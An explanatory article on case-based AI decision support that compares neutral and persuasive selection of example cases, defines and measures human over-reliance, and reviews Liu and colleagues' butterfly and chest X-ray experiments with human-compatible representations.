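# How the choice of supporting examples affects reliance on AI in case-based decisions

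## What is case-based decision support, and what counts as over-reliance?

Case-based decision support helps a person decide about a new case by showing labelled past cases beside it. For example, someone with no medical training has to say whether a chest X-ray is normal or shows pneumonia. Next to it on the screen are two older X-rays, one labelled normal and one labelled pneumonia, which a computer model selected from a collection of about 1,900. The person decides which of the older X-rays the new one looks more like, and then answers.

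Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, ran this experiment with laypeople from an online recruitment platform. The participants first read a short introduction to chest X-rays and had to pass a quiz question on it. They never saw what the model would have answered. With a different rule for picking the two older X-rays, they would have seen different pictures and might have answered differently.

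The older X-rays are training cases, and each has a label, which is the answer already on file for it. A classifier is a program that learns from the training cases how to label new ones, and the label it gives a new case is its prediction. To make a prediction, the classifier first converts each image into a list of numbers of fixed length, called the image's representation. Liu and colleagues tried representations of 50 and 512 numbers.

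The distance between two cases is then ordinary straight-line distance, extended from two or three numbers to hundreds. Subtracting one list from the other number by number, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root gives this distance. With only two numbers per list, a case at (2, 3) would lie 1 away from a case at (2, 4) and 5 away from a case at (5, 7). The nearest neighbour of a new case is the training case at the smallest distance from it. A person might not find the two alike, since the network learned its numbers in order to separate the classes and may have done so with patterns that people find odd or cannot see. Metric alignment is agreement between the cases a model treats as similar and the cases people see as similar.

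### The set-up in symbols

Liu and colleagues describe the setup using three components. A classifier *h* takes a new case *x* and returns a predicted label, ŷ = *h*(*x*), from the set *Y* of possible labels. A representation *g* turns *x* into a list *g*(*x*) of *m* numbers. An example-selection policy π takes *x* and selects *k* labelled cases from the training set to show the person. The person looks at *x* and the *k* cases and chooses a label from *Y*. In the X-ray experiment, *Y* has two labels and *k* is 2.

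In this formulation, *g* consists of the numbers in the last layer of *h* before the part that outputs the label, so the distances that decide which cases appear come from the same network that made the prediction. The distances could instead come from a second model trained only to imitate human judgements of similarity. Its examples might look more convincing, but they would be unrelated to how the first model reached its answer.

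Using past cases to help people make decisions is a much older idea than networks of this kind. Kolodner (1991), in *Improving Human Decision Making through Case-Based Decision Aiding*, proposed that computers should supply the relevant cases, because they are good at storing and retrieving them, and that people should make the decisions. Her proposal grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving stored episodes and adapting them. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, contrasts this with programs that chain general rules together from scratch.

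Retrieved cases in those older systems could contain a lot of information. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) describes advisory systems whose cases warn users about past problems and suggest solutions that users can adapt. In a classification task, a past case has little besides a label, so the person has to rely on how closely it resembles the new case. Their decision therefore depends heavily on which cases the policy picks.

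Researchers have since tried examples as decision aids in several fields. Liu and colleagues cite work on medical diagnosis, recidivism prediction (predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, usually from a table of facts about the person) and detecting deception in written text.

One of the two usual purposes of the examples is justification. The person sees the model's predicted label ŷ for a new case *x*, together with the training case nearest to *x* among those labelled ŷ. If the model predicts pneumonia, for example, the screen shows the pneumonia X-ray closest to the new one as grounds for the prediction. A past case with the predicted label is called a predicted-class example, and a past case with any other label is called an other-class example.

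Neutral selection drops the prediction from the screen. The policy returns the nearest neighbour of *x* within every class in *Y*, whatever the model predicts, and the person weighs them up. Liu and colleagues prefer to keep the prediction hidden here so that it does not bias the decision. (They also tested persuasive selection, which pairs the nearest predicted-class example with the furthest other-class example.)

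When the prediction is wrong, the justification policy still selects the case most like the new one from the predicted class and shows it as support. This raises the concern about over-reliance.

### Accepting and rejecting predictions

In this literature, reliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from trust with the example of a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular suggestion.

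Over-reliance is accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting a prediction when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right predictions and rejecting wrong ones. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use the same scheme in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* and describe over-reliance as the most common error in experiments on AI advice.

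These definitions need care under neutral selection, because the person never sees a prediction to accept. A researcher can observe only agreement, meaning that the person's answer matches the model's hidden prediction. When that prediction is wrong, a match might mean that the examples misled the person, or that the X-ray was hard and the person would have made the same mistake without help.

Average accuracy is a poor guide to over-reliance. Suppose two readers each judge 1,000 X-rays with a model that is right on 973 of them, which matches the 97.3% accuracy of the ordinary X-ray classifier that Liu and colleagues trained. Reader A accepts every prediction, while Reader B catches all 27 mistakes but also rejects 27 correct predictions. Both readers are 97.3% accurate, although only Reader A accepted the model's mistakes.

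| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (973 cases) | Appropriate reliance, answer right. Reader A: 973. Reader B: 946 | Under-reliance, answer wrong. Reader A: 0. Reader B: 27 |
| Model wrong (27 cases) | Over-reliance, answer wrong. Reader A: 27. Reader B: 0 | Appropriate reliance, answer right. Reader A: 0. Reader B: 27 |

Both readers finish with 973 right answers. Reader A over-relied at every opportunity and Reader B never did, yet their average accuracy is identical. (Rejecting a wrong prediction guarantees a right answer only because there are two labels. With three or more, a person can reject a wrong prediction and still choose badly.)

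The problem gets worse when an experimenter compares two ways of presenting the advice. Let *p* be the model's accuracy, *a* the share of right predictions that people accept, and *b* the share of wrong predictions that people accept. In a two-label task,

human accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*).

If a change to the screen made people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong, then with *p* at 0.973 the first term would rise by 9.73 points and the second would fall by 0.27. Accuracy would rise by almost 9.5 points, but over-reliance would also rise by 10. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) make the general argument in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that an intervention can improve decisions solely by getting people to follow the model more often.

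Their way of counting also shows when a person is more accurate than the model alone. The person's final accuracy is the share of cases in which they accept a right prediction plus the share in which they reject a wrong one. The model's accuracy is the share in which the person accepts a right prediction plus the share in which the person rejects a right one. Both sums include the accepted right predictions, so the person improves on the model only if they reject more wrong predictions than right ones. Reader B, who rejected 27 of each, worked much harder than Reader A but was no more accurate than the model.

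In the X-ray experiment, the model was wrong in 2.7% of cases, so even if people went from catching every model error to accepting every one, average accuracy would fall by just 2.7 points. Liu and colleagues reported average accuracy for each condition without breaking it down by whether the model was right, so we cannot tell from those figures how often people accepted its mistakes.

The remedy is to report human accuracy separately for the cases the model gets right and the cases it gets wrong. A recent experiment on a different kind of display shows what this can reveal. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants also saw the two assessments separately. Seeing them made people follow the advice more when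 the assessments agreed, although the experimenters had set the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. People followed both good and bad advice more readily, and got no better at telling the two apart.

That experiment separates how often people follow a model from how well they distinguish its good predictions from its bad ones. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same distinction and defines reliance as only the probability that a person follows the recommendation. It compares people with an ideal rational decision-maker who faces the same task, and calculates how much of the shortfall comes from following too often or too seldom and how much from failing to tell when to follow.

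Over-reliance in this sense describes what happened, and a person can over-rely without behaving foolishly. Schemmer and colleagues note that if a model's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, the best strategy is to always follow the model if it is better on average than the person, and never follow it if it is worse. A layperson working with a 97.3% accurate X-ray classifier would probably do very well by accepting every prediction. The other 2.7% still matter because institutions often keep a human in charge to catch such errors, which a person who accepts every prediction cannot do.

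### How researchers measure reliance

Researchers have not settled on one measure of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured it through behaviour. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance and only 8 reported under-reliance. Six of the 22 used examples as explanations, so most of what researchers know about measuring reliance comes from studies of other kinds of help.

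The review uses "over-reliance" in two senses, so two experiments can both report it and have counted different things. In the body of the review, it means accepting incorrect advice, which is the usual sense. The formula in the appendix is much narrower. It counts only decisions that a person first got right and then changed to a wrong answer because of the advice, and divides them by all the decisions on which the person and the model initially disagreed. Those disagreements include cases where the model was right, so the result depends partly on the model's accuracy.

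The narrower count does respond to a real difficulty. Suppose a layperson would have called a pneumonia X-ray normal anyway, and the model also wrongly predicts normal. The broad definition records over-reliance, though the prediction changed nothing. Schemmer and colleagues think it matters ethically whether the advice talked someone into a mistake or merely coincided with one. They therefore ask each participant to decide alone, then show the advice, then ask for a final decision, and they discard the cases in which the first decision already matched the advice. Two ratios come out of this procedure, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) spells them out:

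- Relative AI reliance takes the cases where the person starts out wrong and the model is right, and gives the share in which the person ends up right.
- Relative self-reliance takes the cases where the person starts out right and the model is wrong, and gives the share in which the person ends up right.

If a reader is initially right on five X-rays that the model gets wrong, and keeps the right answer on four of them, relative self-reliance is 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is over-reliance in the narrow sense, sensibly measured only over cases where the reader started out right and the model was wrong. Separating relative self-reliance from relative AI reliance is particularly important when studying examples. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found higher relative AI reliance with examples than with feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance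 with examples than with no explanation.

About 90% of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this kind of two-step procedure. However, Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent first judgement, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Liu and colleagues used a single step, with the examples on screen from the start. This is closer to how someone might use such a system, but it does not record what each participant would have answered alone.

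Asking people how much they rely on a system is easier than measuring their behaviour, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected self-reported ratings alongside behavioural measures, but the ratings are a weak substitute. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so the self-reports accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the advice.

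## How does the choice of examples steer a decision?

The training collection in the chest X-ray experiment has roughly 950 normal X-rays and 950 pneumonia X-rays. If a screen shows one of each, there are about 900,000 possible pairs. All the X-rays are real, but some pairs make a new X-ray look normal and others make it look like pneumonia.

### Four policies

Let *d*(*x*, *z*) be the distance between the new case *x* and a past case *z* in the model's representation, and let *D*(*y*) be the set of training cases labelled *y*. Liu and colleagues worked with two labels. Here, ŷ is the predicted label and *o* is the other one. In the formulas, "argmin" means the case with the smallest distance and "argmax" the case with the largest.

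| Policy | Cases on the screen | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | One case from each class, drawn by lot | a random *z* from *D*(ŷ) and a random *z* from *D*(*o*) |
| Justification | The nearest predicted-class example | argmin *d*(*x*, *z*) over *D*(ŷ) |
| Neutral selection | The nearest case in each class | argmin *d*(*x*, *z*) over *D*(*y*), for every label *y* |
| Persuasive selection | The nearest predicted-class example and the furthest other-class example | argmin *d*(*x*, *z*) over *D*(ŷ) and argmax *d*(*x*, *z*) over *D*(*o*) |

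Liu and colleagues used random selection as a baseline. They included persuasive selection to test representations, reasoning that if people readily follow the examples it picks, the model's distances must match what people see. They do not recommend persuasive selection for real use.

Justification and persuasive selection both depend on the model's prediction, but neutral selection doesn't. Suppose the representation stays the same and only the last step of the classifier changes, flipping its prediction from normal to pneumonia. The neutral pair would stay the same, but both persuasive examples would change, because the policy would now select the nearest pneumonia case and the furthest normal case instead of the nearest normal case and the furthest pneumonia case.

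How examples affect a decision depends on how the person uses them. Liu and colleagues assume a reader who picks the example that looks most similar to the new case and answers with its label, which they call the natural strategy. Real people might instead remember what the introduction said about lungs, or decide that neither example looks much like the new case. But the simple reader makes the effect of each policy easy to trace. Suppose first that this reader also sees exactly the distances that the model measures, which would be perfect metric alignment.

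### One new case and six old ones

In a hypothetical example, a single number from 0 to 10 represents each case. The class A cases are at 1, 3 and 4.5, and the class B cases are at 6, 7 and 9.5. The new case is at 5.2. Its distances from the A cases are 4.2, 2.2 and 0.7, and its distances from the B cases are 0.8, 1.8 and 4.3.

| Policy | If the model predicts A | If the model predicts B |
|---|---|---|
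| Random selection | Any of nine pairs. The reader answers A for five of them | The same nine pairs |
| Justification | A at 4.5 (distance 0.7) | B at 6 (distance 0.8) |
| Neutral selection | A at 4.5 (0.7) and B at 6 (0.8). The reader answers A | The same pair. The reader answers A |
| Persuasive selection | A at 4.5 (0.7) and B at 9.5 (4.3). The reader answers A | B at 6 (0.8) and A at 1 (4.2). The reader answers B |

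When the examples are selected neutrally, the reader answers A by a margin of only 0.1 and can see fairly clearly from the screen that the case could go either way.

Under persuasive selection, the same case looks easy, and whichever answer the model gives seems obvious to the reader. If the model predicts A, the B example is about six times as far away as the A example. If it predicts B, the A example is about five times as far away as the B example.

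A classifier can predict B for a case whose nearest neighbour is an A, because it need not copy the nearest neighbour. One that calls everything above 5 a B gets all six training cases right and predicts B for the new case. Another that draws the line at 5.5 also gets all six right, but predicts A. The training cases give no reason to prefer either classifier, but the reader's answer would depend on which one was running.

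Justification shows the reader only one example, so they must judge whether it looks similar enough without another to compare it with. A reader who accepts anything within a distance of 1 would accept A at 0.7, and would also have accepted B at 0.8 if shown B instead.

### When does the reader repeat the prediction?

The worked example is an instance of a general rule. Under persuasive selection, the reader compares the nearest predicted-class example with the furthest other-class example. Leaving ties aside, the reader therefore repeats the model's label whenever

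distance to the nearest case in *D*(ŷ) < distance to the furthest case in *D*(*o*).

This can fail only if every case in the predicted class is further from the new case than every case outside it, which is a very demanding condition.

On the line, a prediction can fail to steer the reader only towards the ends. If the new case were at 2 and the model still predicted B, the screen would show B at 6, a distance of 4, and A at 4.5, a distance of 2.5. The reader would rightly doubt the model and answer A. By the same comparison, a prediction of B fails to steer the reader when the new case is below 3.5, and a prediction of A fails when it is above 7. Between 3.5 and 7, the reader gives whichever label the model predicts. Under neutral selection, the reader answers A below 5.25 and B above it, regardless of the prediction.

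A bigger collection of past cases makes the condition harder still to meet. Another predicted-class case can only bring the nearest one closer, and another other-class case can only push the furthest one further out. Adding one more A case at 0 would be enough to widen the stretch in which the reader copies the model, from 3.5–7 to 3–7. With about 950 cases in each class, as in the X-ray collection, a reader who saw the model's distances would presumably almost never escape. (The furthest case could easily be an outlier, which is a problem for other reasons too.)

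Persuasive selection also works when the reader misjudges the distances somewhat. Under neutral selection, the two examples' distances differ by only 0.1, so errors of more than 0.05 in each can reverse the answer. Under persuasive selection, the errors would have to exceed 1.7, so the reader's impressions need to match the model's distances only roughly for the reader to follow the prediction.

### How a hidden prediction gets out

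Liu and colleagues hid the model's prediction under persuasive selection too, so that people would concentrate on similarity. There are good reasons to hide it. *Empowering Humans with Machines* (Liu, 2024) describes an experiment in which people classified short biographies with and without a model's help. When the biographies differed in length from those the model had learned from, people without help happened to agree with 38.9% of its wrong predictions. When they could see the prediction, along with highlighted words, they agreed with 66.6% of the wrong ones. The highlighting may have contributed, but Liu thinks the visible prediction is the likely cause.

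Hiding the AI's prediction serves little purpose when examples are selected persuasively. Someone who knows the selection policy can almost always infer the prediction, since it is the label on the example that looks closer. A nearest-example reader, who chooses the label of the closer example, arrives at the predicted label without knowing that the policy exists.

The reader is also likely to misunderstand the distant example. Neutral selection could also produce a screen with A at 4.5 and B at 9.5, if the collection had no B cases at 6 or 7. The distance to the B example would then be strong evidence for A, because no B case would be closer. Under persuasive selection, the same screen shows only that the collection contains a B case that far away. A person who assumes that each example is the closest of its kind will therefore read far too much into the contrast.

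Leaks of this sort have turned up in a neighbouring field, the study of explanations that select the most relevant parts of a case. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a formal definition. An explanation encodes the label if knowing which parts the method selected helps to predict the label, over and above the values of those parts. In symbols, with *y* the label, *v* the selected parts and *a* their values, encoding means that for some explanations

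probability of *y* given *a* and the selection of *v* ≠ probability of *y* given *a*.

Puli and colleagues give the example of a method that is supposed to explain whether a patient has bacterial pneumonia or a cold. It picks out the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. Neither fact has anything to do with pneumonia, but anyone who notices the pattern can infer the diagnosis from which one the method picks. They also cite a real case from earlier work on handwritten digits, in which learned explanation methods selected a black background pixel that predicted the digit with over 90% accuracy.

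Persuasive selection works much like the mechanism in their definition, except that it picks whole past cases instead of parts of an input and reveals the predicted label instead of the true one. A past B case at 9.5 provides very little information about a new case at 5.2, but the policy's choice of that case from the three available B cases reveals that the model predicted A.

Selection can also make the predicted class look better supported than it is. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that this can happen when a method highlights evidence for the class the model predicted. In the paper's example, a model puts a patient's risk of death at 52%. A clinician starting a shift has time to read only the highlighted parts of the notes, and so can miss the parts that point towards survival. Similarly, when the model predicts A for the case at 5.2, persuasive selection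 leaves out the B case at 6, which is the best evidence against the prediction and only 0.1 further away than the A case on the screen. However, the proof covers a different kind of explanation, and it shows that the distortion is possible, not how often examples would mislead people.

The closest thing to a direct test of the leak is a simulation by Liu and colleagues. They generated 2,000 pictures of two fictional insect species that differ in head size and body size. Tail length and texture also vary but are irrelevant to the species. One simulated reader compared insects by tail and texture alone, so its similarity judgements were no better than chance at identifying the species. Liu and colleagues trained the model's representation on the correct labels together with this reader's judgements of which insects look alike. The model identified the species correctly every time.

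With this representation, the reader was 75.9% accurate under neutral selection and 100% accurate under persuasive selection. It still did not use heads or bodies. It got every insect right because the policy kept pairing the model's predicted label with an example that had a similar tail and texture.

A variant of the task in which the model made mistakes, with an accuracy of about 97.8%, is even more suggestive. Under persuasive selection, four simulated readers all scored between 97.7% and 97.9%, although their own sense of similarity ranged from poor to nearly perfect. Readers who copied the model, errors included, would get these scores, but averages alone can't prove that the simulated readers got the same insects wrong as the model.

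The leak depends on metric alignment. When Liu and colleagues gave the tail-and-texture reader examples from an ordinary classifier's representation, trained on labels alone, its accuracy under persuasive selection was only 70.4%, a little below the 75.3% it reached under neutral selection. The policy still picked the nearest and furthest cases by the model's measure, but this reader often couldn't see the difference. However, a little training on the reader's judgements was enough to make persuasive selection effective. As Liu and colleagues cut the number of judgements, accuracy under neutral selection mostly declined while accuracy under persuasive selection stayed at 100%. This fits the arithmetic on the line, where a reader can still see a wide contrast despite large errors of perception.

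### What happens when the model is wrong

The leak is a problem when the model is wrong, because the reader may copy the mistake. Otherwise it may seem harmless or even helpful, since a reader who copies a good model will usually be right.

Suppose the new case at 5.2 is really an A but the model predicts B. Persuasive selection then shows the nearest case from the wrong class (B at 6) and the furthest case from the true class (A at 1), the reverse of what it shows when the model is right. It leaves out the A at 4.5, which is the closest case in the collection to the new one. Neutral selection would have shown that case, and the reader would have answered correctly. In the X-ray task, if the model missed a patient's pneumonia, persuasive selection would show their X-ray beside the normal X-ray most like it and the pneumonia X-ray least like it.

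Liu and colleagues acknowledge this reversal in their ethics statement, writing that it is completely contrary to the policy's purpose and may lead to over-reliance or even "adversarial supports". An adversarial example is usually an input that someone has altered slightly, in the worst possible way, so that a model confidently gets it wrong, as Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) explain in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*. Here nobody has altered anything. The policy follows its usual rule, but when the model's prediction is wrong, the examples it selects steer the reader towards the wrong answer.

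Whenever the model errs, persuasive selection automatically chooses the same examples an attacker would. Suppose an attacker wants the nearest-example reader to get the answer wrong and may choose one real case from each class. The attacker's best move is to show the wrong-class case nearest to the case being decided and the true-class case furthest from it.

Much like Reader A, who accepted every prediction, the nearest-example reader is about as accurate as the model but over-relies on it in nearly every case where it is wrong. This is a deduction about an idealised reader, and whether real people behave this way is an empirical question.

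Neutral selection doesn't protect the reader from every mistake either. Suppose the network encodes a new A case badly and places it at 8, among the B cases. The nearest B case is at 7, a distance of 1, and the nearest A case is at 4.5, a distance of 3.5. A reader who judges similarity by the same distances will answer B under either policy. Neutral selection helps with errors where a case from the true class still looks closest, and those errors are more likely near the boundary between the classes.

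### Close calls and wide contrasts

However, Liu and colleagues point out a problem with neutral selection near the boundary, where the new case and both examples may look so alike that people can't tell them apart. On the line, all three sit between 4.5 and 6. A person who looks at three nearly identical X-rays may just guess.

The experiment that Liu and colleagues cite for neutral selection gives some reason to doubt that such examples help. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People without help were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Another group also saw the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one from the training data, but not the prediction of the model, which was 87% accurate. They did slightly better, but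 the difference was not statistically significant. Lai and Tan suggest that reading two extra reviews takes effort and that it is hard to judge how similar two texts are. People may also look for the wrong kind of similarity. Poché and colleagues give the example of two objects that are both red and round, where a person may think the colour matters while the model uses the shape.

Persuasive selection makes the two examples look as different as possible, and Liu and colleagues note that people then need less effort to reach an answer. This helps a tired or inexperienced reader who has a very accurate model. Liu and colleagues see neutral selection as better suited to confusing cases that need careful examination, because it lets people study the small differences between cases close to the new one.

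A wide contrast is easier to see, but it may be a poor guide to which differences matter. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) argue for using near misses, which are examples that almost belong to a class but don't. The idea comes from Patrick Winston's 1970 work on teaching a program what an arch is. Two pillars with a roof but no gap between them are a near miss, which shows that an arch needs the gap. A tower of blocks is a far miss, and it differs from an arch in so many ways that a learner can't tell which of them matter. Similarly, a light bulb is easier to explain by contrasting it with a candle than with a cat. The normal X-ray in a collection that is least similar to a pneumonia X-ray might differ from it in the patient's size and posture and the image's exposure, as well as in the lungs.

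This partly supports neutral selection, because its other-class example is the closest thing to a near miss in the collection. But the near misses that Rabold and colleagues generate come with a statement of what is different, such as that Jodie is not Kate's grandfather because she is not male. Two X-rays side by side come with no such statement, and a layperson may never spot the difference that matters.

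For cases near the boundary, Liu and colleagues suggest showing examples from further away, so that people can spot a distinction. A policy could do this evenly, without using the prediction, by showing the second-nearest case from each class. For the new case at 5.2, those are A at 3, which is 2.2 away, and B at 7, which is 1.8 away. The reader, who answered A under neutral selection, would now answer B. So the distance of the examples can settle a close case even when the policy doesn't use the prediction to choose them.

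## What happened when people used neutral and persuasive examples?

Liu and colleagues tested neutral and persuasive selection on laypeople in two tasks, telling butterflies from moths and telling normal chest X-rays from ones showing pneumonia. In both tasks they also compared two representations, one from an ordinary classifier and one trained partly on people's judgements of which images look alike. People made far better decisions with the second representation, and persuasive selection led to better decisions than neutral selection with both. However, the models were almost always right, so the results tell us very little about how the examples affect decisions when a model is wrong.

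### Why a classifier's neighbours can look wrong

Training a classifier to separate classes barely constrains how it arranges cases within each class, so two butterflies that look nothing alike can end up close together. Liu and colleagues call this the metric alignment problem.

A more accurate image classifier may not match human judgements of similarity any better. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner (2022) tested networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and compared the networks' distances between images with human judgements. Accuracy helped up to a point, but among modern networks the more accurate ones matched human judgements less well. Some networks trained for fewer than five passes through the data did as well as the best earlier networks trained directly on human judgements.

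People's judgements of similarity also vary. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued in 1977 that similarity can't be a distance because these judgements depend on context and on which of the two things people start from. Robert Nosofsky showed in 1986 that distances can still fit human judgements very well if each dimension is reweighted for each context. A representation with one fixed set of distances, like those of Liu and colleagues, can therefore only approximate human judgements.

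### Training on human judgements

Liu and colleagues collected triplets to bring the distances closer to what people see. For each triplet, a person looked at a reference image with two candidates below it and picked the one that looked more like the reference.

Suppose the reference is a ringlet butterfly, and the candidates are another ringlet and a peacock butterfly. The person picks the ringlet. All three images have the label "butterfly", so the labels give the network no reason to place either candidate closer. Say that the ringlet is currently at distance 3.0 from the reference and the peacock at 2.2, which is the wrong way round. The triplet margin loss, a penalty that training tries to reduce, is

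max(distance to the chosen image − distance to the other image + 1, 0).

Here the penalty is 3.0 − 2.2 + 1 = 1.8. If training moves the ringlet to 2.0 and the peacock to 2.6, the order is right, but the penalty is still 0.4 because the chosen image has to be closer by at least 1. At distances of 1.8 and 3.0, the penalty is zero and this triplet stops influencing the network.

The network still has to learn the labels. For that, Liu and colleagues used the standard cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If it gives "butterfly" a probability of 0.9 for the reference image, this loss is about 0.11. They added the two penalties together with a weight λ:

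total loss = λ × (sum of cross-entropy losses) + (1 − λ) × (sum of triplet losses).

The network is an ordinary classifier when λ is 1. Liu and colleagues left the version with λ at 0 out of the experiments with people because it learns only from the triplets and can't predict labels. They set λ to 0.5 and called the result a human-compatible representation. In the example above, the total would be half of 0.11 plus half of 1.8, or about 0.95.

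When people judge which of two images is more similar to a butterfly, they sometimes pick a moth over another butterfly. Liu and colleagues tried removing judgements like this that contradict the labels, which made up about 16% of the butterfly judgements and 21% of the X-ray judgements. With 50 numbers per image, filtering reduced the butterfly representation's match with held-out human choices from 76.2% to 70.7%. But it generally led to better decisions in simulations, and the butterfly experiment with people used the filtered version. So "human-compatible" here means compatible with human judgements that don't contradict the labels.

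Because of this, Liu and colleagues tested whether the triplets were only an indirect way of adding label information. They used their fictional insects and a simulated reader whose own sense of similarity identified the species 92% of the time. Under neutral selection, this reader was 89.7% accurate with the ordinary representation and 94.9% with the human-compatible one. Accuracy fell to 72.3% when they made up triplets from the labels alone. It was 96.0% when they used only triplets whose two candidates belonged to the same class, which can't reveal a label. At least for simulated readers, then, the improvement came from the similarity judgements.

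### Butterflies and moths

The butterfly task used 200 ImageNet photographs of two kinds of butterfly and two kinds of moth. Liu and colleagues split them into 120 for training, 40 for tuning and 40 for testing. Eighty online workers each judged 50 triplets, for a total of 4,000.

A separate group of 30 people then classified the 40 test images under each of five conditions. Four conditions combined neutral or persuasive selection with either representation, and the fifth used one random example from each class. Participants saw the two examples' labels but not the model's prediction.

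The screenshots in Liu's dissertation show that participants had to classify each image by deciding which example looked more like it. The question on each screen was "Which reference image looks more similar to the test image?" The instructions therefore made participants act as nearest-example readers. The experiment measured how well they could do this with different examples, but not how many would have chosen to do it on their own. The question was also almost the same as the one in the triplet task, so the human-compatible representation had been trained on nearly the same judgement that the test required.

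| Examples on the screen | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Neutral, ordinary representation | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Neutral, human-compatible representation | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Persuasive, ordinary representation | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Persuasive, human-compatible representation | 97.8% | 90.0% |

With neutral selection, changing the representation raised accuracy on butterflies and moths by 34.8 percentage points, a large effect for a change that users would not know about.

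The 34.8-point gap between the two representations among people is also larger than one would expect from the other measurements. Liu and colleagues showed 30 more people the nearest predicted-class example from each representation and asked which looked closer to the test image. They chose the human-compatible one 53.2% of the time, which is statistically significant but only slightly above chance. Before the experiment, Liu and colleagues had also tested both representations on a simulated reader trained on the human triplets. Under neutral selection, it scored 87.5% with each.

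Part of the gap may be due to chance differences between the networks compared. The same simulated reader scored only 67.5% with an ordinary representation of 50 numbers instead of 512, so scores can vary a lot between ordinary representations. The p-value for the human results is tiny (4 × 10⁻¹⁹), but everyone in a condition saw the same 40 images with examples from the same network, so testing more people wouldn't show whether a retrained network or another 40 insects would produce the same gap.

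### Chest X-rays

The X-ray collection has 3,166 images. One hundred workers judged 20 triplets each, fewer per person than in the butterfly task because a pilot had shown that comparing X-rays is more tiring. For the classification task, Liu and colleagues recruited 296 people, of whom 252 passed the checks, or about 50 per condition.

People found this task much harder, but the pattern was similar. Human-compatible examples raised accuracy by 15.3 points under neutral selection and by 13.0 under persuasive selection. Laypeople with neutral human-compatible examples were right on 79.1% of X-rays, which Liu and colleagues reasonably call impressive. (The model by itself was right on over 95%.)

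It is less clear that better metric alignment caused the large improvement in decisions, because the direct measures of alignment hardly changed. The ordinary X-ray representations agreed with 57.1% to 58.8% of held-out human triplets, where guessing would give 50%. The human-compatible ones agreed with 56.1% to 60.2%, a range that contains the ordinary one. (These figures come from the results table. The text beside it gives values of around 70%, which don't appear in the table.) When people directly compared predicted-class examples, they preferred the human-compatible one 51.6% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

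Noise in the judgements could explain some of this. Laypeople comparing two chest X-rays may often be guessing, and the triplet loss gives a guess the same weight as an obvious choice. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) addresses this weakness in a related task, where people pick the odd one out of three images. Its training method accounts for how uncertain people are about each choice, as well as which image they pick.

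### Why ordinary neighbours did no better than random ones

People did no better with the nearest X-ray in each class, as measured by the ordinary representation, than with one chosen at random from each class (63.8% against 65.9%, a difference well within chance). Liu and colleagues conclude that the ordinary representation is no better than a random one at finding neighbours within a class.

A known effect of long training would produce this. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that when training continues after a network already gets every training case right, the representations of all the cases in a class converge towards a single point, the class average. If 950 pneumonia X-rays sit at nearly the same point, they are all nearly the same distance from a new X-ray, so the nearest one is an almost arbitrary pick. Liu and colleagues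 did not measure whether this happened in their networks. They kept the version of each network with the lowest error on a separate set of images, which may have come from before that stage of training, so we can probably assume only a milder form of the effect at most.

Random examples in the butterfly task provide a check on this account. Each class contains two species. If they are equally common, a random example from the test butterfly's class will be of the same species half the time. If people always got those cases right and guessed on the rest, they would be right 75% of the time, close to the 77.5% that Liu and colleagues observed. A representation that ignored species within a class should give about the same result.

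But people did much worse than that with ordinary neutral examples, at 60.5%, so those examples actively confused them. This result is hard to explain. The nearest moth to a butterfly may tend to be an odd-looking one near the boundary between the classes, which people also find butterfly-like, but the simulations count against this. For the simulated reader, the human-compatible other-class examples were closer to the test image than the ordinary ones 97.5% of the time, so the ordinary moths should have been easier to rule out.

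In the butterfly task, the ordinary neutral examples were worse than random ones. Every condition included examples, so the neutral ones may have been better or worse than no help.

Persuasive selection partly compensated for the ordinary representation's weakness, raising accuracy by 19.0 points for butterflies and moths and by 13.2 points for X-rays. Both policies show the same predicted-class example, so the entire gain came from replacing the nearest other-class example with the furthest. Even a representation that is useless for finding a close match seems fairly good at finding an example that looks different, which is enough to push people towards the predicted label.

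### What the averages can reveal about harm

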